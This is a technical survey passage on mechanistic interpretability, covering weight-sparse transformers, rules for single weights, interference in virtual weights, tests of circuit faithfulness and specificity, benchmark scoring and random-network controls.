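In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models with sparse weights on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest entries of each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be non-zero.

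To find circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks that each have two possible next tokens. For each task, they trained a mask to keep as few nodes as possible while the model still did the task well. The nodes are very small, such as single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single coordinates that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each node the mask removes is fixed at its average value over ordinary text. An edge of the circuit is a non-zero weight between two remaining nodes.

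One task is to close a string with the right quotation mark. The code `print("hello` needs a double quote and `print('hello` a single one. The model does this in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quote. A second neuron is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so the last token attends back to the opening quote. The head uses the second neuron's output as its value, and the sign of what it copies determines which closing quote the model predicts.

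The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues think someone could find it without starting from a task. That would be hopeless in Qwen3-4B, where a single neuron has 7,680 weights.

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same prediction loss. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to match a dense model's loss, because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, not scattered ones. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improves both, but Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens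 of millions of non-zero weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists this as an obstacle.

A small, readable circuit may also misrepresent the model. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits than a dense model. However, pruning also produced a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10.

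In another of Drori's tasks, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. In the pruning data, the two names always differed in gender, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that did not match the second name. Many runs produced circuits that used only this shortcut. These circuits nearly always failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time. Drori set deleted nodes to zero rather than to their averages, and blames the pruning rather than the sparse training for the failures.

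### Writing a rule for one weight

Testing one weight at a time avoids pruning, because the rest of the model keeps running normally. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated such a test for the weights of MLP layers:

1. Set the weight to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change at every position in a sample of text.
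2. Collect the positions that account for 90% of the total change, with up to eight tokens on either side.
3. Ask a language model to write 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short Python function that is true or false at any position.
4. For each rule, remove the weight everywhere except where the rule holds, and then everywhere except where it does not hold.
5. Keep the best rule and test it again on new text.

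Let $L_0$ be the normal loss and $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. Let $L_f$ be the loss when the weight works only where rule $f$ holds, and $L_{\neg f}$ the loss when it works only where $f$ does not hold. Then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\neg f} - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. In an invented example, the losses might be:

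| Where the weight works | Loss |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 2.3400 |
| Nowhere | 2.3410 |
| Only where the rule holds | 2.3402 |
| Only where the rule does not hold | 2.3408 |

Recovery is 1 − 0.0002/0.0010 = 0.8, and inverse is 1 − 0.0008/0.0010 = 0.2. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and one minus inverse, which here is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75.

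A rule that always holds would score perfectly but explain nothing, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any rule that holds at more than half of all positions. A rule that picks 40% of positions at random would score about 0.4. In most of their published examples, recovery and inverse add up to about 1, as they should if the weight's effects at different positions are independent. The inverse therefore adds little information, and the limit on how often a rule may hold, rather than the inverse, excludes vague rules.

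They tested Gao and colleagues' code model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's study, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. A weight passes the strictest test, which they call robust, if its average score over ten new samples of text reliably clears the threshold:

| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
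| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The dense models' rates fall sharply under the stricter tests, which suggests that most of their rules described chance patterns in the sample. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The ranking of the four models is more reliable than the percentages, which varied by up to 30 points in a simpler version of the test depending on which language model wrote the rules.

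The percentages cover only non-zero weights. About 98% of the weights in Drori's sparse model are zero, so a dense model of the same dimensions has 50 times as many weights to explain. At these rates, the dense model would contain about eight times as many readable weights, scattered among far more unreadable ones. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most weights in a sparse model have an explanation if we count the zeros, which do nothing. However, around 85–90% of the non-zero weights still lack a robust rule.

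Some of the rules are very simple. One weight in the code model matters almost only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron in the same model seems simply to respond to numbers, but its nine incoming weights have separate rules, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that responds to verbs of speech has some weights that matter at "said" and "whispered", and others that lower its activation at "thought" and "believed". A description of the neuron's activation would leave out this second group.

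The speech neuron has 86 non-zero incoming weights, but the effects of 66 are too small for the test to measure. Some of the other 20 have rules that make sense but fall well short of the threshold. One weight seems to matter at "would" and "could", but its rule has a recovery of only 0.27.

A rule describes when a weight matters, such as at "import", but not which predictions the weight changes or how. The rules also use only nearby tokens, so they cannot express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Allowing the rule to use tokens up to eight positions back raised the score to 0.83. Some of the weights that failed may therefore have clear roles that the rules could not describe.

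### Connections between features

In a dense model, a better approach may be to look for meaning in the connections between learned features. Suppose an earlier feature $s$ adds the vector $d_s$ to the residual stream when it is active, and a later feature $t$ reads the stream along the vector $e_t$. The direct connection between them is the virtual weight

$$w_{s \to t} = d_s \cdot e_t$$

The weight from $s$ to $t$ is the same for every input, like an ordinary weight. Multiplying it by the activation of $s$ gives the direct contribution of $s$ to $t$ on a particular input.

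Virtual weights have a problem of their own, which the earlier example of three concepts in two dimensions illustrates. If one layer writes each concept along its own direction, and the next layer reads along the same three directions, the virtual weights are:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The model needs only the 1s, which pass each concept on. The other entries, called interference weights, exist only because the three directions overlap, though they make it look as though A suppresses B. They do weaken the readings of A and B when both concepts are present, but they are useless or harmful to the model's predictions.

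In this table, we could remove the interference by ignoring small weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) built a slightly more complicated network in which useful and interfering weights overlap in size, so no cut-off separates them. They suspect that alignment researchers could mostly ignore interference weights if they could identify them, but say this needs much more scrutiny. For instance, interference may be one reason why small, carefully chosen changes to an input can make a network fail.

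In August 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported in Transformer Circuits Thread that they had found interference weights in a real language model, the 2.9-million-parameter one-layer model with a transcoder mentioned earlier. They listed the virtual weights between its input tokens, positions, transcoder features and output tokens. There were 331 million, because each pair had its own weight.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" to any output token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make the predictions worse.

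The researchers used two measures to identify such cases. *Effectiveness* is the size of a weight's effect on the model's output probabilities, whether good or bad. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to output token $j$, it is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1 - p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source and $p_j$ is the probability of the token. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has a negative value.

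Suppose a source has an activation of 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. A weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.5 has an effectiveness of ½ × 4 × 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.005. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.0000045. The second weight is larger, but it has about a thousandth of the effect because its token is very unlikely with or without that weight. Similarly, "utions" had a large weight from "IN", but that weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place.

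Large virtual weights are not always misleading. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these were among its most helpful weights. Across the whole model, the great majority of the most effective weights were helpful. Lower in the effectiveness ranking, helpful and harmful weights were mixed together.

Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, but this still leaves about 100 million, over 30 times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers estimate that preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take only 2.4% of the virtual weights, or 8 million, and that preserving 99% would take 13.6%. They suspect that a better ranking would not help much, and that the model needs to be divided into different features.

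Finding a harmful virtual weight does not let a researcher delete it from the model, because each virtual weight is a product of several matrices, and changing any entry in those matrices also changes many other virtual weights. Weight-sparse training avoids this problem because the connections in the trained model are its own weights. The essay *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* argues that weight-sparse training is the most straightforward way to rule out interference, but at "a terrible cost" in training.

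### A feature for the word "all"

Measuring helpfulness for every connection took too much computation even in the one-layer model. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proposes WeightLens, a method that needs less computation and uses the largest virtual weights to describe transcoder features. It finds tokens and earlier features with unusually strong connections to the feature being described, and adds the earlier features' tokens to the candidates. It then runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps the ones that activate the feature being described.

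Two features of Gemma-2-2B, in layers 18 and 20, both respond to the word "all". Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared their strongest token connections with the contributions they received on an actual prompt, "The team completed all":

| | Layer 18 feature | Layer 20 feature |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with the strongest weights | "All", "all", "ALL" | "Penh", "Gaulle", "Permanente" |
| Largest contribution on the prompt | The token "all" (60.7) | The token "all" (8.9) |
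| Second largest | A feature in layer 0 (8.4) | The layer 18 feature (8.0) |

In layer 18, the weights and the prompt give the same explanation. In layer 20, the token weights point to three fragments of unrelated names, none of which activates the feature. The connection from the layer 18 feature is strong in both explanations, so WeightLens can still produce "all" by discarding the fragments and using the layer 18 feature's tokens, but only because it runs the model to check them.

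WeightLens found descriptions that passed this check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the others probably depend on context, which a single token does not supply. For example, one Gemma feature responds to code that draws charts and has a strong connection from an earlier feature for words such as "plots". The word "plots" alone does not activate the chart feature, so WeightLens discards the connection. The weights do not show whether the connection matters when the word appears in a program.

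### Predicting untried inputs

Researchers can use an explanation that is not tied to one input to predict what the model will do on untested inputs. Gao and colleagues did this with a circuit that determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

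A model that judges nesting by an average can go wrong in two ways. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it treat a simple list as nested, and a very long nested list should dilute the signal until the model closes the list with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues got the model to make both errors, and the long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. An attribution for one short list would not have revealed either error.

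But even this circuit was much harder to isolate than the one for closing strings. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out another 59 units with 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance. In their circuits for more complex tasks, some nodes also serve other purposes.

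Single weights are even harder to explain in dense models, and an experiment in *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) suggests why. The researchers trained a model with dense weights on children's stories, but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Given a description of one of these neurons, a language model could tell which passages activated it with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss. The researchers then trained a smaller dense layer to imitate a sparse one. Each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons, and its weights were a mixture of theirs, so a single weight in such a layer has no single function that a rule could describe.

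Gao and colleagues tried to get around this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. Training a sparse counterpart of a whole frontier model would take far too much computation, so they suggest training one only on a narrow set of prompts, such as those involving deception or refusal. Its explanations would then hold only for such prompts, which defeats part of the purpose of studying weights.

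## Testing an attribution, and how results change with the level

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested their rules for single weights on new text, and most of the rules for dense models failed. Rankings of heads, neurons and weights also need testing, because a scoring method always produces a ranking, even for a network that has learned nothing.

### Six tests

Faithfulness, the share of a behaviour that the circuit preserves on its own, should be near 1. A low value is a failure, and so is a value far above 1, because a circuit that does a task much better than the model does describes the model poorly.

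Completeness is the share of the model's performance that remains when a researcher ablates only the circuit, and it should be near 0. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. A circuit with only the first head has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, because the second head still produces the answer when the first is ablated.

Removing a large number of parts damages a model whichever parts they are. Li and Subramani therefore measure necessity against a random set of parts from outside the circuit, with the same size and the same mix of attention heads and MLP layers:

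$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

If a model normally gets 80% of sums right, 60% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (60 − 20)/80, or 0.5. A value near zero is a failure, because removing any parts of the same kind would have reduced accuracy about as much.

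Consistency concerns single examples. Li and Subramani find a separate circuit $C_i$ for each of $n$ examples by keeping the highest-scoring 10% of units. The task circuit $S$ contains every unit that appears in at least half of these circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

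If an example's circuit has 24 components and 18 of them are in the task circuit, its reuse is 75%. When reuse is low, the task circuit leaves out most of what the method found on any one example. Reuse would be practically zero for circuits chosen at random, since each unit would appear in only about a tenth of them.

A circuit may be necessary for addition only because the model needs it for everything. The test of specificity compares the fall in accuracy on task $A$ from removing its own circuit, $\Delta_A^A$, with the average fall from removing the circuits of other tasks:

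$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_A^A - \text{average over } B \neq A \text{ of } \Delta_A^B$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and removing other tasks' circuits lowers it by an average of 58. The gap is 2 points, so the addition circuit fails the test, even though it looks important when we test it on addition alone.

The last test, which Wei and colleagues used as a control for speech models, repeats the circuit search on an untrained network. If a circuit found there works almost as well, the original circuit reflects the search method more than what the model learned.

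### When the worse circuit scores higher

Researchers rely on faithfulness more than on the other tests, and often use it to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing this way picks the better circuit. They took published circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models and made rival circuits of the same size by swapping some parts for others. For each circuit, they measured faithfulness as how close its output probabilities were to the full model's, and agreement as how often it gave the full model's answer on new prompts. For a task about dates, any valid year counted as agreement.

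The table lists the share of pairs in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness had the lower agreement. The columns differ in what the excluded connections carried during the faithfulness test:

| Task | Values from another prompt | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Continuing a date range with a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
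| Completing Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On the date task with zeros as replacements, faithfulness did no better than chance. But Geng and colleagues always measured agreement using replacement values from another prompt. The last two columns therefore compare faithfulness under one kind of replacement with behaviour under another, so some conflict is expected. The first column is a fairer test. Wrong choices there were rarer and lowered agreement by only 1 to 4 points on average.

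The problem is more common among circuits that researchers would have to choose between. Geng and colleagues ran four automatic discovery methods on the same tasks, using values from another prompt throughout. The less accurate circuit had the higher faithfulness in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

Some of these cases are not clear mistakes. Suppose the full model gives "Alice" a probability of 0.55 and "Bob" 0.45. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 is very close to the model's probabilities but ranks the other name first, while one that gives them 0.90 and 0.10 ranks the same name first but is much further from the model's probabilities. Which circuit is better depends on whether we want it to match the model's probabilities or its most likely answer.

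Geng and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the replacement values. These give the parts of a circuit inputs they would not normally receive, so a circuit can score well because it works well on those inputs. In 100 selected cases where the worse circuit kept its higher score, they restored some of the model's normal signals. The better circuit then scored higher in 96 of them. Seth and colleagues warn that changing the replacement values can also reverse the ranking of discovery methods, so faithfulness scores from different papers are often not comparable.

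### One circuit for two mechanisms

A faithful circuit may also combine several mechanisms that the model uses on different examples. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing two tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other was keeping track of objects. For example, a prompt might put a key in one box and a rose in another, and the model has to name the object in the first box. They searched for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, keeping 5% of the edges each time, and measured faithfulness on both tasks:

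| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits are nearly useless on each other's task, so the model seems to handle the tasks differently. Yet the mixed search produced a single circuit that works on both. Its edges show that it combines the first two circuits, though its faithfulness does not. Of those edges, 15% are shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the boxes circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither.

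The same could happen within one task if the model handles some examples differently from others. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing features such as the number of people in a sentence or the position of the object in a list. They then tested whether a circuit found on one variant was faithful on another. Among 136 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits were faithful on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one was in 86, and neither was in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

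The boxes task accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. The circuits for completing repeated sequences always worked in both directions, but for indirect object identification, the standard test case for circuits, only 3 of 21 pairs did.

Rai and colleagues propose scoring the edges on each example, grouping examples with similar scores, and finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, since two examples can have different scores even when the model uses the same mechanism for both.

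### Components compared with neurons

If a model can use different mechanisms for different examples of one task, we would expect the circuits for those examples to differ. Li and Subramani measured how much they differ at two levels, whole components and single neurons. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, along with Qwen3-4B. For each task, they found circuits on 1,000 examples and measured accuracy on 200 others. They scored components and neurons using both integrated gradients and relevance patching.

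| | Components, integrated gradients | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent but not specific. Most of the same components recur from one example to the next, but removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits show the opposite pattern. Removing a task's neurons harms that task far more than others, but those neurons are only a small fraction of the ones the method selects on a single example. Li and Subramani got these results by setting the removed units to zero. When they replaced the units with average values instead, the gaps in damage widened to 36.1 and 30.7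 points for neurons and stayed small for components, at 1.6 and 6.9 points.

The small gap in the component result may reflect how coarse a unit a whole MLP layer is, more than how models divide up their work. The top 10% of Gemma 2 2B's components is 24 components, and with integrated gradients 20 to 24 of these were MLP layers on every task. The model has only 26 MLP layers, so circuits for unrelated tasks had to overlap, and removing nearly all the MLP layers would ruin any task. The circuits of the other models also contained most of their MLP layers.

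Li and Subramani also removed the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. For most tasks, this harmed other tasks about as much as the intended one, or more. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25% on average. Components can therefore be fairly specific to one task, but this seems unusual.

The low reuse of neurons may be compatible with Arora, Wu and colleagues' finding that about 200 neurons were enough for verb agreement over hundreds of prompts. Their prompts followed fixed templates, and they averaged each neuron's score over all the prompts before choosing which to include. Li and Subramani chose neurons separately for each example, and even their smallest circuits, with 1% of the neurons, contained 2,300 to 3,500 of them. If the same 200 important neurons appeared in every circuit and the remaining minor ones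 varied, reuse would still be low.

#### The exception of indirect object identification

Removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification did not change the models' accuracy on that task. The circuit was neither necessary nor specific, even though it consisted of the neurons that recurred most often.

Li and Subramani found 256 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B that recurred across examples of a task in which the model has to predict a name. Removing all of them left accuracy at 100%. But removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, which is the same in every prompt, while the features that select the name differ from one prompt to the next. A circuit made only of recurring units can therefore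 leave out the computation that a researcher wanted to explain.

On the other tasks, features behaved much like neurons. Removing a task's own feature circuit reduced its accuracy by 28.3% more of the normal level than removing other tasks' circuits did. The difference was 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, but most of that gap came from addition. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, averaging 226 units compared with 2,242. However, the features left up to 53% of the variation in a layer's activations unexplained, and Li and Subramani kept this remainder in place when they removed features. Using autoencoders with four times as many features did not raise reuse.

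#### Shared parts as real reuse

Li and Subramani point out that a lack of specificity, which has so far counted as a failure, could be a correct finding, because training may favour general-purpose parts that many tasks use. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits of all six tasks shared 14 MLP layers and three attention heads. One of these heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text. The other two attend to whichever words matter for the task at hand, which would be useful in almost any task.

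This reading is plausible, and it would make the shared components worth studying for their own sake. But it would not show that a component circuit explains how the model does addition in particular. Earlier studies took overlap between the circuits for two similar tasks as evidence that the model uses one algorithm for both. That inference is weak if the circuits for addition and for science questions also overlap heavily.

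Whether a circuit can be specific may also depend on how narrowly the researcher defines it. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to choose the next step in logical proofs that required either one rule or a combination of rules. They then identified the parts of each combined-rule circuit that were not in the circuits for the individual rules. Removing these parts from a weight-sparse model reduced accuracy on the combined-rule proofs but left accuracy on the single-rule proofs largely intact.

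### The same task, two different circuits

The choice of scoring method can affect a circuit as much as the level does. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one. For the same task and model, the component circuits from integrated gradients and relevance patching had an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when both came from integrated gradients. Two circuits of 24 components each would share about 9 components at an overlap of 0.23 and about 17 at 0.56. The neuron circuits from the two methods had an overlap of only 0.16.

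These circuits cannot both list the most important components. Necessity gives some grounds for preferring the one found by integrated gradients, since removing its components did much more damage, relative to removing a random set, than removing the other circuit's components did. For neurons, necessity is almost identical for the two methods, so it does not help choose between them.

Even a comparison between two circuits from one method can depend on small decisions, such as how to break ties. Sheng and Fu tested whether a dense model and a model with 75% of its weights set to zero used the same attention heads. They compared the ten highest-scoring heads from each model and found a high overlap when they broke ties by a fixed rule, but a much lower one when they broke them at random. A rule that always picks the head listed first, for example, will make two models with many tied heads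 appear to agree even if they have nothing in common. The overlap between groups of connections was low whichever rule they used for heads, and sometimes close to what random selection would give.

### A benchmark with two scores

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tries to make methods comparable by fixing the models, prompts and replacement values. It covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe how it scores circuits. For each method, it builds circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's graph upwards, and measures the faithfulness of each. If $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the graph, the two scores are

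$$\text{area} = \int_0^1 \text{faithfulness}(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{distance} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - \text{faithfulness}(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

The area score (officially the circuit performance ratio) is for finding parts that help the model do the task, and higher is better. The distance score (circuit-model distance) is for explaining what the model does, and its ideal value is 0.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues identify two faults in the area score. First, faithfulness has no upper limit, so a circuit that exaggerates the model's preference at one size can make up for useless circuits at other sizes. Second, half of the total comes from circuits that contain more than 50% of the graph. Circuits with less than 1% contribute hardly anything, even though small circuits are the ones a person might be able to understand.

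They propose a measure called compactness to correct both faults. It replaces faithfulness with a quantity that cannot exceed 1, the share of prompts on which the circuit scores the right answer above the counterpart prompt's answer. It then averages this share over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%.

Three hypothetical methods show how much the choice of score matters. The first finds circuits with a faithfulness of 1 at every size. The second finds nothing useful up to 10% of the model, then its faithfulness reaches 1 at 20% and 3 at 50%, and returns to 1 for the full model. The third uses a random order, and its faithfulness stays at 0 up to 50% and then rises to 1.

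| Method | Area (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) | Compactness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful at every size | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Useless when small, exaggerated when large | 1.65 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The second method does best on area, although its small circuits do nothing and its large ones misrepresent the model. It does worse than a random order on distance. Compactness ranks the three sensibly, but it misses parts whose effect is too small to change the answer, because it only records which answer scores highest.

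By November 2025, gradient methods had very good distance scores on the easiest task. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients scored 0.04 or less on indirect object identification in all four models, compared with about 0.7 for random orders. Harder tasks left more room for improvement, with a best distance of 0.18 on the difficult science questions. One team in the shared task used a form of consistency to build its circuits rather than to test them. It improved the circuits by resampling the training examples and discarding edges whose scores changed sign between samples.

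In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues reported that Matryoshka Attribution, the mask-learning method, ranked first on the benchmark's official leaderboard. Its average area score on the secret test set was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%.

A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits favoured the right answer several times more strongly than the full model does. The distance score, which is the measure meant for explanation, must then be at least 4.6, since the average gap from 1 cannot be smaller than the gap between 1 and the average. By that measure the winning circuits are much worse than a random order, because they were trained to favour the right answer as strongly as possible. Training the same scores with a different loss could produce circuits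 that match the model.

Compactness is a more useful comparison for small circuits. On this measure, Matryoshka beat integrated gradients for some kinds of unit and did slightly worse for others. When Arora, Acharya and colleagues sampled small budgets more often during training, Matryoshka beat integrated gradients, but its area score fell.

They also used the ranking from one task to build circuits for another. In Llama 3.1 8B, rankings transferred well between subtraction, addition and a task about months, and the same two attention heads scored highly in all three. They take this as evidence that the rankings generalise, which is reasonable for such similar tasks. But a ranking would also transfer if it consisted of parts that every task needs, so transfer is evidence of a shared mechanism only if the ranking fails to transfer to unrelated tasks.

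### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions. They had tested so many spots that some were bound to match by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness, because many of its methods produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights.

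In one example from the paper, the researchers replaced the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers. They ran the model on 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for directions in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is the easy case, because a standard correction for the number of directions tested would remove the result.

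An effect is harder to interpret when it is large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. A classifier trained on a random network's activations can do better than guessing, because those activations still carry information about the words in the sentence. Similarly, the vowel circuit in Wav2Vec 2.0 did far better than guessing but only 11 points better than a circuit from random weights.

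The proposed remedy is a significance test, in which the researcher runs the same analysis on, say, 20 randomised copies of the network. If the real network's result beats all 20, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, just under the conventional 5% threshold. Other controls are narrower. For example, randomising a single block of layers tests whether the finding depends on what that block learned, and shuffling the labels tests whether the method would find a pattern for any set of labels. Several of these controls need at most one extra forward pass, so the added compute is not a good reason to leave them out.

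More than one explanation can pass such a test. The paper describes this as the deeper problem and attributes it largely to overdetermination, in which several routes through a network are each enough to produce the behaviour. In the earlier example of two interchangeable heads, a circuit with either head is faithful and as small as possible. A random network would contain neither head, so both circuits would pass the control, and preferring simpler explanations would not help to choose between them. The paper recommends reporting all the circuits that fit the evidence and using more varied interventions to narrow them down.

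Some researchers would reply that a trained network carries out one particular algorithm, and the aim is to find it. The paper does not reject this view, but points out that it makes the problem more pressing, because anyone who claims to have found that algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. A researcher who only wants to predict or change a model's behaviour may accept any circuit that works, but must still show that it works better than one from a random network.

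### The missing comparison for weights

Li and Subramani's comparison does not include weights, and studies of weights have run only some of the same tests. Yu and colleagues measured the faithfulness and completeness of DiscoGP's masks. Wei and colleagues ran the untrained-network control on speech models. Bushnaq and colleagues went further than the usual ablations by letting an adversary choose what to remove, and compared decompositions from different training runs. Arora, Acharya and colleagues traced refusals to a small share of a model's weights and checked that other abilities survived, which is close to a test of specificity. None of these studies compares weights with neurons and components on both consistency and specificity, using the same models and tasks.

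A researcher could make this comparison with existing methods by scoring every weight on each example separately, keeping the top 10%, and calculating reuse and the specificity gap as before. Reuse would probably be low. A weight's score on a prompt includes the activation it multiplies, so if a neuron is inactive, all its outgoing weights score zero. We should not expect those weights to recur much more reliably than the neurons themselves.

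Specificity is harder to predict. Yu and colleagues' masks for two pronoun tasks shared almost no weights, but this is weak evidence of specificity, because two masks for the same task might share just as few. A direct test would be to remove each mask's weights and measure accuracy on both tasks.

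## Using attributions to change behaviour

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the best place to change a fact in a model is not necessarily where an attribution shows the fact is stored.

The assumption came from causal tracing, a form of patching that other researchers had introduced the year before. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which should continue with "Seattle". Causal tracing adds noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" until the model can no longer answer, then restores normal activations in one part of the network at a time to see which parts bring "Seattle" back. Restoring MLP layers in the middle of the network had strong effects, so the researchers who developed the method wrote new facts into those layers.

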